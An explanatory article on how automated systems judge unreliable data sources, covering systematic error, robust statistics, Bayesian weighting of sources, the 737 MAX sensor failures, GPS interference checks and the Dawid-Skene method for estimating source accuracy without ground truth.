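# How automated decision systems judge unreliable data sources, look for better ones and act under uncertainty

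## How does judging a source differ from tolerating noise?

An automated decision system is a machine or program that takes in data and produces an action or an answer. A thermostat is a simple example, while autopilots, credit-scoring programs and chatbots that answer from web pages are more complicated. Each system turns data into output using a rule, called its decision procedure, that is either set by an engineer or learned from examples. A source is anything that supplies the data, such as a sensor, a database, a document, a website, a person or another model.

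Averaging, the best-known remedy for unreliable data, works only on noise, which is random error with no consistent direction. Over many readings, the overshoots and undershoots largely cancel. But consulting a source repeatedly doesn't help if it is a miscalibrated sensor, a forged document, or a customer record that was correct until the customer moved house. Handling such sources requires the system to judge how far to trust them, whether another source is worth finding, and what to do if there is none. A system can tolerate noise very well and still be unable to make these judgements.

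### A thermometer that reads three degrees high

A thermometer in a room at exactly 20 degrees has two faults. Its readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 2 degrees, and a worn part adds 3 degrees to every reading. After 100 readings, the standard error (the random error left in the average) is 2/√100, or 0.2 degrees. The average therefore comes out near 23, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22.6 to 23.4, far from the true temperature. Ten thousand readings would cut the standard error to 0.02 but still leave the average about 3 degrees too high. Counting both faults, the typical error falls from 3.6 degrees with one reading to 3.0 with a hundred, and more readings barely reduce it further.

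The 3 degrees are a systematic error. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines this as the component of error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Such an error usually has one cause or a few, all pushing the same way, so the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *systematic error* describes it as correctable in principle, by subtracting the offset. But the offset is hard to find. Colclough (1987) pointed out in *Two Theories of Experimental Error* that a constant error produces no differences between readings, so nobody can infer its size or direction from the readings, however many there are. Someone has to check the thermometer against a known temperature, for example by putting it in melting ice, where it will read 3 instead of 0.

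Colclough sorted the errors of repeated measurements into four classes: constant, random around some value other than zero, random around zero, and non-random, such as an error that grows steadily with time. Averaging removes only errors that are random around zero. The thermometer's error belongs to the second class, which combines a constant error with a random one. Colclough thought non-random errors were far more common than people realise.

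Real instruments often have a bias that varies from place to place but is similar at neighbouring points. *Calibration of imperfect geophysical models by multiple satellite interferograms with measurement bias* (2018) simulated such data 500 times and found that the error in the estimates did not fall to zero as the number of observations grew. Adding sources typically helped, and comparing them made it possible to distinguish measurement bias from flaws in the physical model being tuned. Even an unlimited number of sources would typically leave some uncertainty about the model's correct settings and the size of its flaws, because a wrong setting and a flaw can affect its output in much the same way. Bias can also affect reward, the score from which some AI systems learn what to aim for. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) calls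 corrupted reward a harder problem than noisy reward, because the observed score may not be an unbiased estimate of the true one.

Noise and bias are two kinds of degraded data. The table adds four more.

| Kind | Example | Does averaging help? | What does help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Readings scatter around the true value | Yes; the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings | More readings |
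| Missing | A sensor drops out in extreme heat | No; the average of the readings that did arrive leaves out the hot days | Finding out why the gaps occur; a second source that covers them |
| Out of date | An address from before a move | No; ten copies of the old record agree | A date on every record; a fresh check |
| Biased | The thermometer above | No | Comparison with a trusted reference, then a correction |
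| Falsified | Someone has altered a log file | No; a forger can choose both the number and the size of the false entries | Proof of origin; a source outside the forger's control |
| Conflicting | Two altimeters show 1,000 and 3,000 metres | Only if the gap is mere noise; otherwise 2,000 may be wrong too | Grounds for trusting one over the other; a third instrument |

### Five probes and the median

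Taking the median of several readings can tolerate a large error better than averaging them, and it doesn't require working out which source failed. If five temperature probes in a tank read 20.1, 19.8, 20.3, 20.0 and 80 degrees, the mean is 32.04, a temperature that no probe reported. The median, which is the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 20.1. If the fifth probe had read 8,000, the mean would have been about 1,616, but the median would still have been 20.1.

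*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a similar example with a misplaced decimal point. Recording 6.31 as 63.1 in a set of five length measurements raised the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 but left the median at 6.28. The usual measure of resistance to bad readings is the breakdown value (or breakdown point), the smallest proportion of readings that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. One reading is enough for a mean. *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) shows that the median of an odd number n of readings requires (n + 1)/2, which is three of the five probes. If a second probe jumps to 80, the median rises to 20.3 at most. If a third does too, perhaps because all three share a power supply, the median is 80.

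Rousseeuw shows that no estimator that shifts and stretches along with the data can tolerate more than about half of the readings being bad, because beyond that point the bad readings are the majority and can't be distinguished from good ones by the numbers alone. The median is also less precise than the mean when nothing is wrong. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives the median's variance with well-behaved data as πσ²/(2n), where σ is the standard deviation of one reading and n is the number of readings. For 100 readings from a thermometer with 2 degrees of noise, the standard error is 0.25 degrees for the median and 0.20 for the mean. The median of those readings would also be 3 degrees too high, just like the mean, because every reading carries the same offset.

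These methods have a further limit, which is deliberate. Rousseeuw lists it among their assumptions: "We do NOT model the outlier generating process." An outlier is a reading far from the majority, and it may be correct. Rousseeuw and Hubert give the example of a cluster of 47 stars in which four giants make a standard fitted line slope the wrong way. A robust fit ignores the giants, yet astronomers had measured them accurately; they belong to a different population of stars. The probe at 80 degrees could likewise be broken, or it could be the only one near a fire, and the median would be 20.1 in both cases.

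### What one report is worth

To tell those two cases apart, a system needs an estimate of the probe's reliability, which is the probability that a source's report is correct under given conditions. For example, a camera that identifies vehicles well at noon may do badly in fog. Once the system has this estimate, the laws of probability determine how much a report should change its belief.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the odds after the report (posterior odds) equal the odds before it (prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For a source that answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability r whichever answer is true, the ratio is r/(1 − r).

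Suppose a control program estimates a 10% chance that a valve is open, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time reports it open. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 9 to 9, so the posterior probability is 50%. A program that accepted the sensor's reading without weighing it against the 10% estimate would be wrong half the time in such cases.

The effect of the same report depends on the source's reliability. At a reliability of one half, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 10%, because the report is no more informative than a coin toss. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* uses that as the lower boundary, defining a less-than-fully-reliable source as better than a randomizer but short of a truth-teller. Below one half, a report is evidence against what it states. If a sensor that is right 30% of the time reports "open", the belief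 should fall from 10% to about 4.5%.

Many sources are more accurate for one answer than the other, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives an example of a test that is positive in 99% of cases where a condition is present and 2% of cases where it is absent. The condition has a prior probability of 0.5%. A positive result multiplies the odds by about 50, but this raises them to only 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

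### What noise tolerance leaves out

The valve calculation took the sensor's 90% as given, but somebody or something had to establish that figure. Judging sources in this way is the first of three abilities that a purely noise-tolerant system lacks. It requires evidence beyond the latest report, such as the source's past record, a calibration test, or knowledge of who controls it. Intelligence services make this a separate step. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives an example in which an officer rates an informant D, meaning that the informant is not usually reliable and is of doubtful honesty, but has provided some valid information in the past. The officer revises the credibility of the informant's message only after assigning the rating, using rules attached to it. When a source has no rating and no record, a system has to estimate reliability and truth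 together, which is much harder.

The second ability is to look for other sources. When three of the five probes read 80 degrees, no analysis of the five readings can establish the true temperature, but a sixth thermometer on a separate circuit might. A system with this ability detects when its evidence is too weak for the decision and gathers more by reading another instrument, searching another database or asking a person, provided the answer is worth the time and resources.

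Sometimes there is no sixth thermometer, and the system must act while the doubt remains. The best action then depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. If overheating would ruin the tank and an hour without heat would do no harm, switching the heater off is reasonable even if the probes are probably faulty. Abstention means declining to answer or act because the evidence is too weak, and a fallback is a simpler or safer way of running when data fail. Both differ from treating the median reading as the true temperature.

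### Is the difference only one of degree?

A statistician may doubt that judging a source differs from tolerating noise, because a single model can cover noise, bias and distrust together. Such a model gives the thermometer's offset its own probability distribution and treats each source's reliability as another unknown quantity. In the science of measurement, Colclough called this idea the "randomatic" theory, since it treats every error as older practice treated random ones, and he thought it lay behind the recommendations of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. He rejected it, arguing that probabilities based on no data are unrealistic and that the method can understate the largest error possible in a particular experiment. But he held the method to a severe standard, since he wanted bounds that nearly always contain the true value. Someone content with well-founded probabilities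 has less reason to reject it.

The mathematics of present-day versions of the idea is also hard to fault. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, start by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the source's record. After c correct and w incorrect measurements, the expected reliability is (c + 1)/(c + w + 2). A source with 18 right and 2 wrong gets 19/22, about 0.86, and its next report has a likelihood ratio of 19 to 3. This expected reliability replaces r in the valve calculation. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes the philosopher Erik Olsson's model of trust, which makes the same substitution. Economists have used Bayes' rule in the same way for readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is, according to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*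 (2026).

The objection is right that one model can include everything, but that model still needs evidence about the source's reliability. With no record of the source, the same formula gives an expected reliability of 1/2 and a likelihood ratio of 1, so the report changes nothing.

Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, prove a sharper version of this. They combine one sound experiment with many studies that each carry an unknown bias. If the model allows the biases to take any value, the extra studies don't change the result. If it assumes that the biases average out to zero, the studies help, but there is usually no reason to believe that assumption. If it estimates the average bias from the same studies, the answer stays where the experiment alone had put it, but the stated uncertainty shrinks without justification.

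In their illustration, Wu and colleagues use a trial in Atlanta of letters that compared households' water use with their neighbours'. The estimated effect in the full trial was −0.48, a reduction in water use. They split the data into 100 parts, left one as a proper experiment and deliberately biased the other 99.

| Data used | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full trial | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
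| One part, unbiased | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 |
| The same part plus 99 biased ones, bias estimated from the same data | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 |
| The same, with calibration studies | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 |

The interval in the third row is narrow but in the wrong place. Calibration studies corrected this in the fourth row. They tested a made-up treatment that could have no effect, so any effect they showed had to be bias. These studies do the same job as the melting ice and have the same limitation. A thermometer that reads 3 degrees high in ice may read 5 degrees high in steam, and the correction here likewise works only if the bias in the calibration studies resembles the bias in the data of interest. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026), a comment on the paper, singles out this assumption. It held in the Atlanta example because the researchers had created both biases themselves.

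Someone also has to build the model, because a program that takes the median of five probes has no variable for a shared power supply, and reading the probes more often will not add one. Adding an error term is not enough by itself. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, fitted a deliberately imperfect simulation to data. Ignoring the imperfection gave biased and overconfident answers. Allowing for it corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true physical values only when they also supplied realistic prior information about how the simulation was wrong.

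Finally, a model of this kind takes in data and returns probabilities. If the probabilities are inconclusive, they stay that way until new data arrive, and the model does not switch on another sensor to get more. Decision theory can extend the model with a list of possible actions and their costs, so that the program also calculates whether another reading is worth taking. The program can then look for better data and act under uncertainty as well as judge its sources, but only because an engineer has listed the actions, set the costs and connected the sensor.

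## How can a machine tell that one of its inputs has failed?

A control program can catch some broken sensors from their readings alone. In the earlier example, one probe reads 80 degrees in a tank of water at 20. The simplest check, a range limit, would reject a reading of 8,000 but accept 80, because liquid water at ordinary pressure lies between 0 and 100 degrees. A limit on the rate of change would catch a jump from 20 to 80 within a minute. A 10-kilowatt heater warms a tonne of water by only about 0.14 degrees a minute, so the probe must be either broken or responding to something other than the heater. Engineers often add a check for readings that are too steady. A working probe's readings always scatter a little, so one that returns exactly 20.31 for an hour is probably stuck.

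A thermometer that reads three degrees high passes all of these checks, since its readings are plausible, change at a plausible speed and scatter normally. Checks on the wiring also miss this kind of error. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the fuselage that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A computer tests each vane's electrical circuit and stops labelling its data "valid" if it finds a break or a short, according to the US aviation regulator's summary of the aircraft's review (FAA, 2020). A bent or miscalibrated vane still has a working circuit, so the computer labels its wrong angles valid and sends them on.

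### Two sensors, or three

Comparison with a duplicate can expose such a fault. If one thermometer reads 20 degrees and its neighbour 26, at least one of them is probably wrong, though how probable this is depends on their noise. If each has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, and two sound thermometers will differ by 6 degrees or more in about 3% of comparisons. A program that raised an alarm each time would produce too many false alarms. Setting the limit at three standard deviations, or 8.5 degrees, makes false alarms rare but lets a 3-degree offset through. Averaging the readings before comparing them makes such an offset detectable, because the averages of 100 readings from each sound thermometer should differ by only about 0.3 degrees.

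When two sensors disagree, a program can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. It can stop relying on both, or act on whichever reading is safer to believe. With a third sensor, it can see which reading is out of line. If the readings are 20, 26 and 20.2, it can discard the 26 and carry on, but with two sensors left it can only detect the next fault, not tell which sensor has failed. A fourth sensor would let it handle two faults that came one after the other. If two sensors could fail at the same time and give matching bad readings, it would need five, so that the three working sensors could outvote the two faulty ones.

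### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but its MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) software used readings from only one. MCAS compensates for the aircraft's large, forward-mounted engines. When the angle of attack is high, as in a tight turn or a near-stall, it moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, which makes the control column feel heavier to the pilot.

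Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA found that wrong data from a single vane had activated MCAS. A workshop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's vane during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed.

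The design of MCAS made the effects of the bad reading worse. Each command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the software, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the vane still showed a high angle. An alert for disagreement between the two vanes worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

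On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely at their destination. After the first accident, the FAA concluded from this that an average crew could diagnose and handle the failure. After the second, it required a design whose safety did not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

The revised software compares the two vanes' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight, along with a related function that adjusts the stabilizer for speed. This works with only two sensors because the aircraft can fly without these functions, so the software doesn't have to identify which vane is wrong. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and ordinary differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

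When the left and right vanes differ by less than 5.5 degrees, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left angle, the right angle and its own previous output. The FAA says this works well against a vane that oscillates slightly. But the previous output is not an independent measurement, so the software can end up following a faulty vane. Suppose the right vane reads 4 degrees high. At a true angle of 3 degrees, the vanes read 3 and 7, and if the previous output was 3, the middle value is 3, which is correct. When the true angle rises to 8, the vanes read 8 and 12, and the middle value is 8, which is also correct. When the true angle falls back to 3, the three numbers are 3, 7 and 8, so the output is 7, the faulty vane's reading. No alarm sounds, because the vanes differ by only 4 degrees.

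Boeing therefore also limited the damage that an undetected error could do. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes high, and it stops before the stabilizer has moved too far for the pilots to counter with the control column alone. These limits matter most when a vane's circuit fails outright, because MCAS then keeps running on the other vane with nothing to compare it against. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

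To address the miscalibration itself, the FAA also required airlines to hold each vane at known angles in a test fixture and check its readings before the aircraft could return to service. A final independent check for bias was added to the repair manual.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A program with a model of how a quantity should change can test a sensor without a second sensor to compare it with. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, does this in normal operation. It predicts the next value from its current estimate and the model, takes a reading, then moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading. It also tracks the variance of its predictions, which measures how far off they are likely to be.

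Suppose the filter predicts 100 with a variance of 4, and the sensor's noise has a variance of 5. If the two errors are independent, the gap between reading and prediction has a variance of 4 + 5 = 9. The test divides the squared gap by this figure:

d² = (reading − prediction)² / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

A reading of 112 gives 12²/9 = 16. If the threshold is 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations, the filter rejects the reading and keeps its estimate at 100. Accepting the reading would have moved the estimate by 4/9 of the gap, to 105.3. With a correct model and normally distributed errors, a sound sensor would produce a test value of 16 or more only about once in 16,000 readings. To test several sensors at once, the filter replaces the single variance of 9 with a matrix of variances and uses a threshold that depends on the number of readings.

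Even a working sensor exceeds a threshold of 9 about 0.27% of the time, or about ten times an hour at one reading per second. The system should therefore ignore an isolated outlier and declare the sensor broken only after several in a row. The 737 MAX's disagreement alert, for example, appears only when the angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

The test misses slow drift. Suppose the true value stays at 100 while the sensor's reading rises by 0.5 each time, and the model allows for enough random change between readings to keep the prediction variance at 4. The filter accepts each reading and moves its estimate 4/9 of the way towards it, so its predictions follow the sensor. Leaving noise aside, the gap between reading and prediction settles at 0.5 ÷ 4/9, or about 1.1, which gives a d² of only 0.14. After 100 readings the sensor is 50 units too high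 and the estimate is about 49 too high, but the filter hasn't rejected any readings. With this threshold, a steady drift has to exceed 4 units per reading before the average gap alone is large enough for rejection.

Testing the average of many gaps can help, because the gaps should cancel out if the sensor and model are both sound. A drift of 0.5 per reading becomes detectable at three standard errors after about 64 readings, when the sensor is 32 units off. A drift a tenth as fast takes about 6,400 readings, by which time the error has reached 320 units. Slower faults therefore do more harm before this test detects them. Catching them sooner requires an outside reference, such as a periodic calibration.

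A wrong model can cause the opposite failure by making the filter reject good data. Suppose the true value has jumped to 112 because someone opened a valve that the model leaves out. The filter rejects the first correct reading and keeps predicting 100. Its prediction variance grows while it goes without data, and if the value stays at 112, the filter accepts the fifth reading. But if the value keeps rising by 2 with each reading, the gap between reading and prediction grows faster than the variance allows for, and the filter rejects every reading. The test can't show whether the sensor or the model is at fault, just as comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong.

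Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the model instead of deriving one from physics. In a robot or a car, the network can learn from recordings of normal operation to predict each sensor's reading from the others, for example a wheel's speed from the motor current, the steering angle and the speeds of the other three wheels. A large gap between the predicted and actual readings then suggests a fault. The network can capture relationships that no engineer has written down, but like a hand-built model, it can mistake unfamiliar conditions for a fault. If the recordings contain only dry roads, it may flag working wheel sensors throughout a drive in snow.

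False alarms are a particular problem for learned detectors because real faults are rare. Suppose a detector checks a car once a second, wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks, and a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving. It will produce 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 3,600 for every real fault. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if they were independent, but a snowy road can cause false alarms for much longer than three seconds. High accuracy on a test set is also weak evidence that a detector will catch faults unlike any in that set. Because real failures are scarce, developers often have to create the test faults themselves.

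### Calculating a substitute reading

Once a system has rejected a reading, it can sometimes calculate the missing quantity, such as airspeed, from other instruments. Airliners normally measure airspeed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air in forward-facing tubes with that of the still air around them. Ice can block several of these tubes at once, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

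A wing's lift depends on airspeed and angle of attack, so a computer that knows the lift and the angle can work out the speed:

V = √(2nW / ρSC)

Here W is the aircraft's weight, n is the load on the wings as a multiple of that weight (1 in steady level flight), S is the wing area, and C is the lift coefficient, which the computer looks up from the angle of attack. If ρ is the standard density of air at sea level, V is close to the speed shown on the airspeed indicator. An aircraft weighing 2 million newtons (about 204 tonnes), with 360 square metres of wing and a lift coefficient of 0.45, flies at 142 metres per second, or 276 knots. The calculation doesn't need a pressure reading from the blocked tubes. Boeing's 787 can display an airspeed calculated from angle of attack and inertial measurements when its normal airspeed data fail.

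The substitute speed is accurate only if its inputs are. One extra degree of angle of attack adds roughly 0.1 to the lift coefficient of a typical airliner. If the vane reads one degree high, the calculated speed in this example falls to about 250 knots, which is 26 knots too low. The computer also needs a good estimate of the aircraft's weight and has to allow for the flap position.

The same equation can also estimate angle of attack from airspeed, which would give an aircraft with two vanes a third estimate to compare. But the airspeed has to be independent of the vanes. On the 737 MAX, the aircraft's computers use angle of attack to correct their pressure readings, so a single bad vane can corrupt both the angle of attack and the airspeed. This is why the checklist for disagreement between the vanes sends the crew straight to the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

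Pilots can also manage without a calculated speed, because a known nose angle and engine power produce a known speed at a given weight and altitude. The 737's checklist for unreliable airspeed has long relied on tables of these settings. The FAA says the revised checklist lets the crew identify a reliable airspeed indication without looking up the tables, to reduce their workload.

### Satellite navigation

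Satellite navigation receivers also use spare measurements to detect errors. A receiver finds its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. It must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. Four measurements nearly always fit some position exactly, even if one is wrong, so the receiver has no way to check them. With a fifth satellite, a large error in one distance usually means that no position fits all five measurements.

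In aviation, this check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. It has been known since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, which describes a more advanced version for several satellite systems. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) notes that five satellites may reveal a large error without showing which satellite caused it, because whichever one the receiver leaves out, the remaining four fit perfectly. With six satellites, leaving one out leaves five, which can still disagree, so if one satellite is faulty, only the set that excludes it will be consistent. The table compares these counts with those for sensors that all measure one quantity directly.

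| Sensors measuring one quantity | Satellites in view | What the system can do about a single fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Produce a value, with no check on it |
| 2 | 5 | Detect that something is wrong |
| 3 | 6 | Identify the faulty source and exclude it |

More satellites allow more cross-checking. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* puts the number of usable satellites at five to ten for one system and 25 to 35 for several combined, but it also notes that using more satellites makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

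All of this assumes that a fault makes the measurements inconsistent. In spoofing, a transmitter on the ground sends counterfeit satellite signals. A competent forger chooses a false position and calculates the distance from there to every satellite, so the distances agree however many signals there are, and RAIM finds no error. In a presentation, the FAA (2015) called RAIM "only partially effective" against spoofing and warned that a false position could reach the pilots' displays without any alert. RAIM can still help if the receiver picks up a mixture of real and counterfeit signals, because these may conflict.

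Jamming, which drowns out the signals with radio noise, is easier to notice because the receiver loses its position, but it can still be dangerous. In May 2026 a small medical plane crashed into a mountainside in New Mexico, killing four people, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Funk (2026) reported in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* that the pilots had been warned to expect the jamming, and experts said they should have been able to land using ground-based beacons or by sight. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

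### Interference with airliners

Interference has become common on some airline routes. Airlines reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Reports can increase because crews become more alert to a problem, so automatic recordings are better evidence. In the aircraft data used in IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), losses of GPS signal roughly doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then rose slightly to a provisional 57.1 in 2025.

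Boeing's own monitor runs in the aircraft's maintenance system and logs the symptoms of interference and where they occurred (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*). *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) gives results from 886 aircraft, nearly all long-haul 777s, between June 2024 and May 2025. Of 305,510 flights, 90,532 (about 30%) had a GPS event. Among the affected flights, 72% lost the signal, 19% had position errors and 9% had errors in date or time. The symptoms cleared before landing in 92% of cases, which leaves roughly 7,000 flights on which they did not.

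Boeing's rate is much higher than IATA's. IATA counts only signal losses, but signal losses alone affected more than a fifth of Boeing's flights, so the routes these aircraft fly probably explain much of the difference. Murphy reported events on 77% of flights through the airspace around Ankara and 52% around Helsinki. Neither figure describes the average airline flight worldwide.

Spoofing can affect much more than the map display. It can trigger false warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, or shift the aircraft's clock. Murphy noted that many aircraft functions use satellite time without any cross-check. Other functions compare satellite data with other sensors, but engineers designed those comparisons for ordinary signal failures, and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. The FAA, quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*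 (2026), warns that the effects can also outlast the attack. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

An inertial navigation system is the most useful check on board because it receives no radio signals. It starts from a known position and adds up every acceleration and turn since then. Its error typically grows by a mile or two per hour, so a false satellite signal that suddenly shifts the reported position by 50 miles is obvious, but one that shifts it by a mile an hour looks like normal inertial drift. Many aircraft also use satellite positions to correct the inertial system as they fly, so a false satellite position can corrupt the inertial position it should be checked against. Boeing is working on updates to make these combined systems more resilient.

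Other remedies act on the signal or the receiver. Europe's Galileo satellites can attach a cryptographic code to their messages, which lets a receiver confirm that Galileo produced them. The receiver can then detect forged messages, but a device that immediately retransmits genuine signals can still mislead it about its distance from the satellites. Adaptive antennas can reduce reception from the direction of a hostile transmitter. Murphy said work on standards for fitting them to airliners was only beginning, and a major difficulty was keeping the integrity checks sound while the antenna is active. A standard for receivers that use several satellite systems on two frequencies should appear in early 2027.

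Regulators also need to detect interference from the ground. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a September report by the US government's auditor, found that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks from spoofing and jamming and had not defined a way to detect all such threats in real time. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine recommendations.

Murphy expects aircraft to keep needing other sources of position and time, because satellite navigation can be made only so robust. Inertial systems can cover short outages, and ground beacons can cover longer ones. IATA advises crews to compare their position with beacons, inertial systems and what they can see outside, and to check it with air traffic control before troubleshooting.

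## How can a system learn which sources to trust without knowing the truth?

An engineer can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, and an airline can check an angle-of-attack vane by holding it at a known angle. But a program that reads thousands of websites, or collects labels from hundreds of paid workers, usually has no correct answers to check them against. It can still estimate how reliable each source is by comparing their answers, because accurate sources agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

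### Three websites

Suppose websites A, B and C answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is yes for half of them. A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If the sites' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely, these three figures are almost enough to work out how accurate each site is.

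Two sites agree when both are right or both are wrong. The arithmetic is simplest after rescaling each accuracy p to 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect source, and rescaling the agreement rates in the same way. The rescaled agreement of two sites is then the product of their rescaled accuracies. Writing these accuracies as a, b and c gives three equations:

ab = 0.48, ac = 0.16, bc = 0.12

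Multiplying ab by ac and dividing by bc leaves a² = 0.64, so a is 0.8 and site A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that uses this calculation to label training data for machine learning, combining rough sources such as keyword searches and face detectors. On relatively simple tasks, the program estimated the sources' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier programs.

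Knowing the accuracies changes how a program should settle disagreements. Suppose A answers yes while B and C answer no. A's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 9, B's divides them by 4, and C's divides them by 1.5. The odds end at 1.5 to 1, so yes is 60% likely and the majority is probably wrong. A disagrees with both B and C on 12% of the questions. Because majority voting picks B and C's answer each time, it is right on 87.6% of the full list, which is worse than copying A. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority voting implicitly treats all sources as independent and equally reliable.

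The three equations also have a second solution, in which the sites are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. These usually wrong sites would agree with each other exactly as often as the usually right ones, so the program needs one more fact, such as that A is better than chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that one such fact is enough even when yes and no are not equally common and each source has different error rates for the two answers, as long as all three sources' answers carry some information. The calculation then uses how all three sources answer together as well as how often each pair agrees. According to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), an uneven mix of questions adds only one unknown, the share of questions whose answer is yes.

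A program needs far more data to estimate accuracy without an answer key. With 100 known answers, it could measure A's accuracy with a standard error of 3 percentage points. It would need about 2,600 questions in this example to get the same precision from the sites' agreement alone. This is mostly because site C is so close to guessing that its agreement with the others is hard to distinguish from chance.

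### Dawid and Skene's loop

The best-known method for this problem came from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the observers who fill in patients' records make mistakes when the patient's true condition is unknown. Anyone who knew the true answers could easily calculate each observer's error rate, and anyone who knew the error rates could easily estimate the answers. Their algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

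1. Guess the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each source's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to better sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 2, sources get partial credit when the correct answer is uncertain. If that answer is 70% likely to be yes, a source that answered yes gets credit for 0.7 of a correct answer.

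The table shows a simplified version of the loop run on the three websites, with one accuracy per source. It assumes there are so many questions that sampling error doesn't matter.

| Stage | A | B | C | Probability that A is right when B and C disagree with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 88% | 86% | 70% | 34% |
| One round later | 86% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| Two rounds later | 86% | 83% | 61% | 45% |
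| Eventually | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The majority vote overestimates C's accuracy, because C gets credit whenever it and B outvote A. As C's estimated accuracy falls, its votes lose weight and A's gain. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes about a dozen rounds to start accepting A's answer when B and C outvote it, and many more to reach the correct figures.

Their full version gives every source a table of error rates instead of one accuracy, so it can represent an observer who often records mild cases as severe but rarely does the reverse. With four possible answers, each observer has 12 separate error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of labels needed therefore grows with the number of sources and with the square of the number of possible answers. The method is still in use. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*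 describes the same two alternating steps in a manual page for software that combines paid workers' answers.

Logical constraints can reveal errors that checking for agreement misses. If one program labels a phrase as a city and another labels the same phrase as an animal, at least one of them is wrong, even though they answered different questions. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used both constraints and agreement to estimate programs' accuracy on four real data sets, without using any correct answers. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

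### Scoring the web by its facts

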